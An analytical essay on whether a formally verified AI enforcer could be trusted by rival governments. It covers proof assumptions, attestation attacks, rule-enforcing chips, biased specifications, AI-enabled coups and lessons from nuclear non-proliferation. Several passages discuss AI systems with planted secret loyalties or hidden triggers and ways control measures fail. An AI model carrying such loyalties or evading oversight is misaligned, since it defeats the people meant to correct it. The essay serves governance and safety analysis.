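The most useful real example is seL4, the verified operating-system core that kept attackers away from the flight software in DARPA's drone tests. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers take for granted, including the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and of the code that manages the processor's caches. The proof begins only after the computer has started up, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. People have reviewed all these parts by hand.

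The developers also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. A misbehaving device that can write directly to memory could overwrite the verified code. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. On one point about the kernel's own use of memory, readers must trust that the developers identified every necessary condition, because the proof checker does not check this.

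seL4's developers worry much less about the proof itself, and they advise anyone who is worried about it to worry about the assumptions instead. On some processors they have verified the final machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. Users still have to check which results apply to them, because the proved properties vary by processor and configuration.

A drone's owner can accept these assumptions because she wants the drone to be secure, so she has no reason to tamper with its processor or install a faulty device. A rival government, however, needs protection from the system's owner, which is the enforcer itself. For that government, assuming that nobody has tampered with the hardware means assuming that the enforcer is honest, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Proving things about a stabilization system is also harder than it was for seL4,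 whose proof concerns a computer program and not the behaviour of other countries.

### Guarantees about the physical world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, put the general objection well in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dalrymple and colleagues had thanked him for feedback on their paper, but he said their approach to the problem "just moved it around a bit". Developers have to show that the world model is close enough to the real world instead of showing that the AI is safe. He thought they would do better to ask directly which dangers worry them and why each might or might not happen.

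He also doubted that anyone could verify the AI itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Verifiers could make the task easier by treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact, but he thought their conclusions would then be irrelevant. Dalrymple's gatekeeper avoids part of this difficulty because it checks what the AI proposes to do, which doesn't require proving anything about the powerful model itself.

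Moving the problem into the world model can still help outsiders if they can inspect that model. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of criticism, arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model only makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge any assumption they do not accept. This is a good answer for a power grid, since engineers from different countries largely agree about how electricity behaves. But a system that might disable foreign laboratories needs a model of those laboratories, including where they are and how well they are defended. A government would normally keep that information secret, so the outsiders with the most to fear would probably be shown less of the model than anyone else.

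Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they will not crash, despite millions of dollars of investment.

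Dickson thought biology would be much harder. He argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter answered that he was attacking a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires recognizing those pathogens, not simulating the human body. This is a fair reply, although the paper also describes a more ambitious system that would put a limit on the harm any given sequence could do. The equivalent narrow task for AI enforcement is proving that a system will never send a signal outside its own country's networks. That is much easier than proving that it will use force abroad only when necessary,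 which is the proof the coalition would need to justify intervening.

Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, as the sample specification does, and that the paper accepts verification methods of different strengths. This answers the accusation, but the probability still comes from the model, which may be wrong. The history of engineering suggests that an imperfect model can still be worth having. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues report that better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Those engineers could compare their theories with thousands of bridges, but nobody will have earlier attempts to stabilize the world with which to compare the model.

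The paper also contains a bolder argument. The scenarios people fear most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for that, it must be predictable enough for somebody to model accurately. This may well be true, but it does not help a rival that needs a model its own experts can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate. They propose letting the model include many possible reactions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

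A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, another defence of the approach, asked how anybody could model human psychology for such a proof. A set of reactions narrow enough to let a useful system pass may leave out what people really do. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that researchers could find a set that was both realistic and useful, and added that there would be no point in monitoring a system that truly had a guarantee. The point about monitoring is mistaken, since the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can reveal when the model is wrong. The question about psychology is much harder to answer, and it is the one that matters to a foreign government, because the model would have to include that government's own reactions.

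### Tying the proof to the machine

Several technologies might reduce how much a rival has to take on trust. The most developed is remote attestation, a way to check whether the running system is the one the proof covers. When a computer loads a program, a secure part of its processor calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the program. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A rival can then check the signature remotely and compare the hash with that of the verified program.

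Attestation is part of confidential computing, which also hides a program's data from the owner of the machine. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Dalrymple said that people were starting to build it into GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He wanted similar protections to keep a powerful AI contained. Attestation is much less convincing when others distrust the machine's owner. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server attaches a device costing less than $1,000 to its memory. They used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. An enforcer has physical access to its own servers, so it could use an extracted key to sign a false report. A rival must also trust the manufacturer, and China would have good reason to hesitate if the key came from an American company.

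Zero-knowledge proofs might help with secrecy. They let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have only about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row, so 20 right answers convince him that the colours are different, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

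A coalition could use the same principle to show that it has a valid certificate without revealing the system or the certificate. A rival needs to know only that the certificate is valid, so hiding it would do little to weaken the rival's trust. Hiding the world model would weaken that trust much more, because the rival would learn only that the system was safe under assumptions it had never seen. As a compromise, the coalition could publish the specification and most of the model, and hide only facts such as the locations of laboratories. The rival would then have to decide whether the hidden facts could affect the system's safety.

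None of this is ready for systems of the size that stabilization would require. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and methods for securing the software supply chain were all relevant, but needed further work to adapt them to the scale of the problem.

### Chips that enforce rules

The operator could still replace the system with one that nobody had verified. Dalrymple also discussed a possible remedy on the podcast, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check whatever the chip was about to do against a set of rules, and a sealed enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tried to break in. "Flexible" means the parties in charge could change the rules after selling the chips.

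A coalition could bind itself by having the stabilization system's chips run only a program whose certificate several members had checked. Any new program would then need all their signatures. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggested chips that work only in a certain place or stop working after a certain time. With a time limit, an operator who took control of the machines could no longer use them once the members stopped renewing their approval. These measures would protect a member that held one of the keys, but they would not stop the operator from secretly running something else on ordinary chips.

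The same hardware could be used to control everybody else. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a data centre where an AI allocates computing power, keeps out unauthorized programs and enforces any legal limits on computation. If the coalition sold chips of this kind abroad and kept the keys, it could switch off a foreign laboratory without sending a drone or breaking into a network. A country buying the chips would want to know that the rules could not change without its consent, but that depends on who holds the keys, which it could not learn by inspecting the chips.

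Dalrymple and colleagues thought in 2024 that location limits and remote off switches might be feasible even if the most ambitious kinds of verified AI were not. But their paper notes that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the underlying hardware, so the hardware for these controls would have to withstand such attacks. The flexible version of this hardware was still a design in 2025, when Dalrymple and Ammann co-wrote reports on how to build it. In 2026 Ammann listed hardware security as a possible application of ARIA's tools, which is some way from having a chip that a suspicious government would accept.

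### Evidence and authority

Even if engineers closed every gap, a proof would be worth only "as much as the set of parties willing to act on it", as Ammann put it in ARIA's current thesis. She was thinking of a regulator that accepts a company's safety case, or an engineering team that builds on another team's verified component. The parties in each case have already agreed to work within the same institutions. But a government that refuses to recognize the coalition could check the certificate, find no mistake in it, and still treat the first intervention on its territory as an attack.

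Checkable proofs could still make consent easier to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that countries cooperate more easily when they can verify one another's conduct without much trust, and that this partly explains several nuclear treaties. Proofs could let a government check what it was agreeing to before it joined, and later show the other members that the operator had broken the agreement, but they would offer neither advantage if there were no agreement.

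Suppose police officers search a house and can prove that they entered only the rooms named in their warrant and took only the things it listed. The owner has no complaint about how they searched. She can still ask who signed the warrant and whether that person had any authority over her house, because the officers' proof covers neither question.

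## Whether the specification would entrench its authors

The officers in that example enforce a law as well as a warrant, and the law may favour the people who wrote it. Dalrymple saw a similar danger in his own programme. In the 2024 thesis, he called it "a substantial risk" that a method for making AI provably follow any specification would also work for specifications that the people affected had little part in writing. A proof is just as strong when the specification is unfair, and the checker cannot detect the unfairness.

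The specification's authors could give themselves a lasting advantage without bad intentions. The same thesis warned that models of crime or social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice, both through the numbers a modeller has to choose and through the structure of the model. A specification for a system that polices the world's AI would contain many such choices.

### Four ways to write in an advantage

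A rule against harm needs a baseline to compare outcomes with. Dalrymple's sample specification uses what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and Kolly and Segerie wanted the system to respect the boundaries of existing entities. Both start from what people hold now. Suppose one country dammed a river thirty years ago and takes most of the water, and a verified system now manages the region's supply. Releasing more water would leave that country worse off than if the system had done nothing, so it would count as harm. If the system released no more, the farmers downstream would be no worse off than before, so their shortage would never count. The country with the dam would keep its share for as long as the system ran, regardless of how it got that share.

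The same baseline protects people much less if the world model predicts a terrible future without the system. The sample rule counts harm only to people who would otherwise have been unharmed. If the model gives a 30 per cent chance that somebody's AI will kill everyone unless the system acts, then in those futures the system could injure anyone without breaking the rule, because everyone would have been harmed anyway. So the more dangerous the coalition thinks the race is, the more harm the rule would let its system do. A separate limit on all the harm the system causes would close this gap, but the coalition would have to accept a tighter rule for itself.

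**The omitted harm.** Kolly and Segerie's examples of things to forbid are raising people's chance of dying and hurting them physically. davidad would add a minimum standard of living. Taking away a country's right to build advanced AI might break none of these rules. If the country started out as rich as the coalition's members, and AI then raised the members' incomes by 10 per cent a year while the country's stayed the same, the members would be almost seven times as rich after twenty years, and the system would have recorded no harm. The country could ask the coalition to count the lost right as a harm, but a system bound by that rule could hardly stop anyone from building advanced AI. A coalition that wanted to be fair could instead guarantee the country a share of the gains.

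**The power to amend.** When people add a new concept to the world model, somebody has to rewrite the existing preferences in the new terms. Kolly and Segerie compare this to "rebasing", which programmers do when they move their changes onto a newer version of a program. This apparently routine work can have large consequences. For example, a specification might require the system to shut down uncontrolled advanced AI, and ten years later a country might build computers out of living nerve cells. Somebody would have to decide whether those count as AI, and that decision could close an industry even though no stakeholder had changed its preferences.

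The coalition could make amendments difficult, but that would also protect the founders' mistakes. If every change needed three-quarters of the votes, a founder with 26 per cent could by itself block the removal of a clause that favoured it.

A rule might forbid large training runs outside approved facilities. It would apply to everyone on paper, but it would exempt the operator in practice if the operator owned the only approved facility. The operator would have a good reason for this arrangement, because somebody has to maintain the system and prepare its successor, which requires advanced AI. But if only the operator's researchers may run the experiments, they will eventually be the only people who know how to build the next system.

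### From coups to a verified enforcer

The broader argument about AI and power does not depend on verified systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Anyone who tried this in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do the work of people who might refuse. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days.

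Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were most worried about AI workers loyal to a single leader, AI systems with planted secret loyalties, and one group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The Cognitive Revolution episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives an estimate of 10 per cent for the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This figure is a judgement, but it is high enough to matter.

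Verification helps most against secret loyalties. A plotter could no longer rely on a hidden trigger and would have to put the loyalty in the specification or the world model. For example, they could define a "dangerous facility" by a size threshold just above the size of the operator's own data centre. The checker would pass such a clause, but people could find it by reading it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which she wants people to audit most carefully.

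Whether the system is loyal to a single leader depends on the specification's clause about who may give it orders. If the specification requires it to carry out the operator's orders, the proof guarantees that it will, whereas the KGB officers could refuse theirs. If the specification forbids attacks on members' parliaments, nobody can order the system to carry one out, which is a better guarantee than any army can give. Verified AI would thus be more reliable than soldiers both at obeying orders and at refusing forbidden ones, and an outsider's opinion of it should depend almost entirely on what the specification permits.

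Davidson's remedy would use this reliability. On the Future of Life Institute podcast he suggested AI systems that follow the law and company rules instead of the personal commands of a chief executive or president, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. He hoped such systems would be maintaining a balance of power before events began to move very fast. A proof could show outsiders that a system worked this way. But whoever can change the law or the company's rules could change what the system does, so the power to amend them would matter even more.

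Exclusive access is the mechanism that verification does least to address, because a coalition that disables other people's AI projects creates it on purpose. A much milder version already exists in Glasswing, an Anthropic project that gives selected organizations access to a powerful model. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that by all accounts the company is behaving responsibly. But it objects that one private institution decides which infrastructure is important enough to protect, and whom to trust with a dangerous capability, without agreed criteria. The operator of a worldwide defence system would make such decisions about whole countries.

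Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar now thinks this could happen while the ordinary checks on power formally remain in place. As Zershaaneh Qureshi summarizes her view, laws, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes might have little effect on an elite with vast AI workforces. The coalition's own reviews could weaken in the same way. Members might keep voting every year on reports written by the operator's AI, and members that had closed their own AI industries would have trouble checking those reports.

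People disagree about how permanent such an advantage would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that concentration through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established", and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a sensible standard, and applying it to Dalrymple's plan means asking whether each safeguard would still let people correct an unfair arrangement after the operator had become much stronger than everybody else.

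### What the safeguards could correct

The plan's most distinctive safeguard is to keep the specification to a short list of prohibitions. davidad argued that laws have done much to reduce bad things overall by drawing ever more precise lines around definitely bad things. A short list also imposes less on people. For example, two governments with opposed religions could both accept a rule against releasing plagues.

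However, if a specification omits a value, the system will override that value whenever it conflicts with a listed goal. If the list covers plagues but omits a country's right to develop its own technology, the system will override the right whenever doing so reduces the chance of a plague. The list is closest to neutral when the system only has to avoid causing harm itself. Dalrymple also thought that keeping the stop-gap forever would mean "astronomical waste", the loss of most of the good that the future could contain.

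The plan therefore needs an expiry date. The designers would train an agent with rewards that turn negative after a deadline, so that it does best by finishing and shutting down properly. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. The timer stops the agent from prolonging its own rule, but it doesn't constrain the people who run the agent, who could start a new one immediately.

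The specification is also harder to trust over a longer term. Kolly and Segerie reported that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. Under the 2022 draft, the same short list of prohibitions would have to keep people safe for some decades.

Weekly terms would not help much if the members never had anything better to switch to. One reader of the 2023 explanation doubted that the plan would let AI safely automate safety research, and so understood it as a "stable end state" instead of a stop-gap. If the reader is right, the members would face the same choice each week between renewing the policy and having no protection. Over ten years they would vote about 520 times, and they might treat nearly all the votes as a formality.

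Reversion has a similar weakness. Members who deleted an unfair policy would have to return to the modelling, bargaining and planning that produced it. That would probably take less than the year or more it first took, but a government would still hesitate to give up its protection for months because one clause was unfair to someone else. A coalition could make reversion more useful by keeping a narrower policy ready, such as one that only defends computers and watches for new diseases. Members could then remove the power to disable laboratories without losing all protection.

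Published specifications with recorded approvals would make unfairness easier to find. Under Dalrymple's plan, a country could look up who had approved the clause that closed its laboratory and prove that it had objected. Ammann wants tools that also expose hidden assumptions and let people trace the origins of particular choices. An auditor with such tools might well notice the suspicious size threshold. But the country would still need a court, a vote or a powerful ally to do anything about it.

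This is why Ammann's call for contestability matters more than the records do, although she has not proposed a design for it. At a minimum, a country would need a hearing before judges the operator did not appoint, and the judges would need the power to suspend a clause while they considered it. The court could deal with an unfair baseline or a self-serving exemption without stopping the whole system. But it could not make a much stronger operator obey unless the specification required the system to stop when the court ordered it to. Verification would be valuable here because members could prove that the system would stop on the court's order.

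### Who could refuse to renew

An expiry date helps only if somebody can refuse renewal. When the coalition is new, a dissatisfied government could leave and return to its own project, so the others would have to take its complaints seriously. After ten years without a laboratory, it might have no engineers left who knew how to build one.

The operator's lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small economic lead could become a large one even if both sides are on the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. But AI might make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader starts 10 per cent ahead and growing at 10 per cent a year. After nine years its output would be twice its rival's, and about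 eleven months later it would be eleven times as large. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since output becomes infinite in year ten, but the lead would widen whenever growth speeds up with the size of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the leader could then turn its temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing sources of power that nobody has used yet.

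A government voting on renewal at that point would be choosing between the existing arrangement and one the operator could easily build without that government. Its vote might still be legally valid, but a vote against renewal would no longer be much of a threat to the operator.

Legislatures have tried expiring powers many times, with mixed results. The Constitution of the United States barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and that clause could not be amended until then. Congress banned the imports from 1 January 1808, the first day it could, and by then South Carolina was the only state that still allowed them. The Constitution also gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, with no end date, and no state can lose that vote without its consent. California and Wyoming each have two senators, although California had nearly 70 times as many people at the 2020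 census. The 1808 date made it possible to remove an indefensible privilege on schedule, while the states that benefit from the Senate rule can block any change to it.

Emergency powers are a less encouraging comparison. In 1974 the British Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act whose powers would lapse after six months unless renewed. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than a quarter of a century, then passed permanent legislation. In 2001 the American Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The National Security Agency had used one of the other two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. That power became notorious after a leak in 2013, and it lapsed in March 2020 when the two houses failed to agree on terms for renewing it.

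The worst case is the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without the German parliament. It was due to expire in April 1937. By then the government had banned every party except the Nazi Party, and the parliament renewed the act without opposition. The expiry date was clear, but the only people who could enforce it belonged to the party it was meant to restrain.

The British army is a better model for a verified enforcer. Since the Mutiny Act of 1689, Parliament has almost always authorized military discipline for only a limited period, and it still has to approve the current law every year. It hardly ever refuses, but governments could not pay or discipline an army for long without its agreement, so they had to keep asking for it.

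Expiry has worked best when an independent body had to renew the power and the people using it could not continue without renewal. The shared hardware and time-limited chips discussed earlier would let a coalition copy this. Members would also need enough engineers and defences of their own to survive a refusal to renew. That complicates a plan to close down dangerous projects, since the skills needed to replace the system are close to those needed to compete with it.

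The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed another device for emergencies in his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*. Each extension of emergency powers would need a larger majority, rising to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Applied to a verified enforcer, the rule would let any group of members with slightly more than 20 per cent of the votes eventually end a policy. A government that had fallen behind would need a few allies to do this, so the operator would have to keep the policy acceptable to nearly everyone. But a small group could threaten to end a fair policy unless the others paid it. The rule would also fail if votes were allocated by strength, because the operator's share would grow with its lead.

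### Compared with an unverified race

The people who would enforce the coalition's rules can fairly compare them with the alternative. If the race to build AI ended with one winner, that winner might command a loyal automated army and civil service under no published rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists automated armies and civil services among the developments that could concentrate power, and adds that automated forces are especially attractive targets for cyber-attacks because the attacker might gain control of them. A coalition that shared authority, published its specification and used software that nobody could hack would be safer in almost every respect, and its members could at least object to specific published rules.

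But several companies and governments might stay close to one another in the race, as they have so far. None of them could then dictate terms, and a coalition that disabled its rivals would create the concentration of power it claimed to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the result depends on accountability and on who has authority in practice. With widespread access, more people could correct an unfair arrangement, but more could also cause a catastrophe.

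The 10 per cent estimate for a coup can serve as a rough figure for the risk of leaving things alone for thirty years, although it covers many kinds of coup besides the result of a race. If a coalition served six five-year terms, each with a 2 per cent chance that the operator would escape control for good, the total risk would be about 11 per cent. The coalition might still be worth having for its protection against catastrophe, but it would be no better than the race at preventing permanent rule by a few people. At half a per cent per term, the total would be about 3 per cent. To get near that figure, the members would have to settle who can refuse renewal, and give them the means to do so, before the system first runs.

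## What nuclear non-proliferation shows

With nuclear weapons, governments have already had to decide who may refuse an arrangement of this kind and what to do about those who refuse. Most states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they have. A few states have bombed or sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes without anyone's permission. Iraq, Syria and Iran all belonged to the treaty when other states attacked their programmes, so their cases are evidence about both methods.

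### The treaty bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection. All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

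The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They count material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

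The agency cannot force a state to comply. Its 35-state board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or do nothing. A member can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must name the events, but the other members don't have to agree. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 during a dispute over inspections, suspended the withdrawal, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The right to leave is a large part of why membership is still voluntary decades after a state signs, but it also means that the treaty is weakest when a government most wants a bomb.

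The most common complaint is that the treaty favours the states that already had weapons. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The cutoff gives the five recognised states an advantage through what looks like a neutral technical clause. The other members once had some leverage over the five, because the treaty's first term lasted only 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, in return for promises that included a stronger review of progress on disarmament. The five still have their weapons, and the other members can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

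A country's consent can also last after the government that gave it has fallen. Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, under the Shah, and the revolutionary government that replaced him in 1979 inherited the obligation. It could have withdrawn at any time and has not, which is better evidence of consent than the original signature.

Few countries have built their first nuclear weapon since 1970. Global Security Review's *The Pitfalls of Offensive Counterproliferation* (2026) counts India, Pakistan and North Korea, but South Africa also built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused because, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains, the data cannot show whether countries gave up a bomb because of the treaty or joined it because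 they never wanted one.

### Osirak and after

Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

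In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but forced it onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later got a larger reactor without inspectors.

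Supporters of the raid can answer that Saddam, who had invaded Iran the year before and would invade Kuwait in 1990, might have decided to build a bomb even without the raid. He would then have had a working reactor and trained staff to start from. Nobody can know whether he would have done so, but the raid, usually cited as a successful preventive strike, is at best a mixed example.

The 1991 Gulf War stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, though American bombers missed some sites because the United States did not know about them. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to let inspectors find and dismantle what was left. Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice, but the order came from a body whose authority it had accepted when it joined the United Nations.

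In 2003 the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland invaded Iraq because they believed it still had banned weapons programmes, although the Security Council had not passed a new resolution authorizing war. IAEA inspectors had been back in the country for months and had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Several governments had agreed with one another, but they had relied on overlapping intelligence, so their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one government's opinion. Agreement among voters who all depend on the same world model would have the same weakness.

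Israel's 2007 strike on Syria turned out better. It heavily damaged a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains and never rebuilt it, and a few years later Islamic State overran the region. Few foreign leaders complained. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the site because he expected severe blowback from attacking a sovereign country without warning.

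Sabotage can be quieter than bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them in countries with no part in the dispute, but it was designed to do damage only where it found specific equipment.

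### What a handful of attacks can prove

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that gained time came well before any threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

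Most of the 16 were part of larger wars. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure, against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Osirak and al-Kibar. Even if all three had worked perfectly, they would prove little, because a method that works only 37 per cent of the time will succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty.

Attackers also choose their targets. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so one raid was enough. Fuhrmann lists many attacks that governments seriously considered and then abandoned, including American plans against China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and Indian plans against Pakistan in the 1980s. The United States held back partly because it expected heavy military losses. The average result of the attacks that happened is therefore weak evidence of how the abandoned ones would have turned out.

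*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Their decisions depended on how threatening they found the target, and a history of violent conflict was a strong predictor. The journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) gives its coefficient as 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Individual cases also don't all fit the average pattern, since India and Bush both cited condemnation as a reason to hold back.

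Much of this research examines only whether an attack succeeded. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, objects that this leaves out dangerous reactions by the target. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesized that such reactions are more likely from a country that has mastered the whole process of making bomb material, because it can rebuild and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Her example in 2011 was Iran. A country with a single research reactor may instead give up after a raid because rebuilding costs too much.

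### Iran since June 2025

UN inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had restricted them since 2021 and had left questions about undeclared material unanswered for years. But they could still measure its stockpile, and had verified 432.9 kg of its 440.9 kg of most enriched uranium. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that their agency had "no indication" of a systematic programme to build a weapon.

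The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the order of events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that agreement in November, after the board demanded information about the stockpile. By then, Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 17 and 26 February 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again.

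Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power station. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. The United States was one of the four governments that introduced the resolution (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026), although American bombing was one reason the inspectors had left. In his report of 13 November, Grossi could not give the location of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

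The strikes almost certainly delayed Iran. Grossi said in late 2025 that they had set it back "considerably", and in October 2026 he told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding, as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reported. The strikes may also have discouraged other countries. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) argues that governments with less invested than Iran may now be more reluctant to start. But Grossi also said that nothing replaces access to the sites, and the attacks ended the inspections that could have shown how long the delay was.

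Experts disagree about the damage to the treaty. Horschig's *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (2025), written before the second war, argued that the strikes had not set back non-proliferation diplomacy. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that by 23 November 2026, Iranian lawmakers had drafted bills to leave the NPT and were waiting for a decision from the state's leaders. Iran has not left, so Horschig's judgement may still hold.

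Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from attack. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb, and has not suffered such an attack. A government that compares the two could decide never to start a weapons program, or to finish one quickly and in secret.

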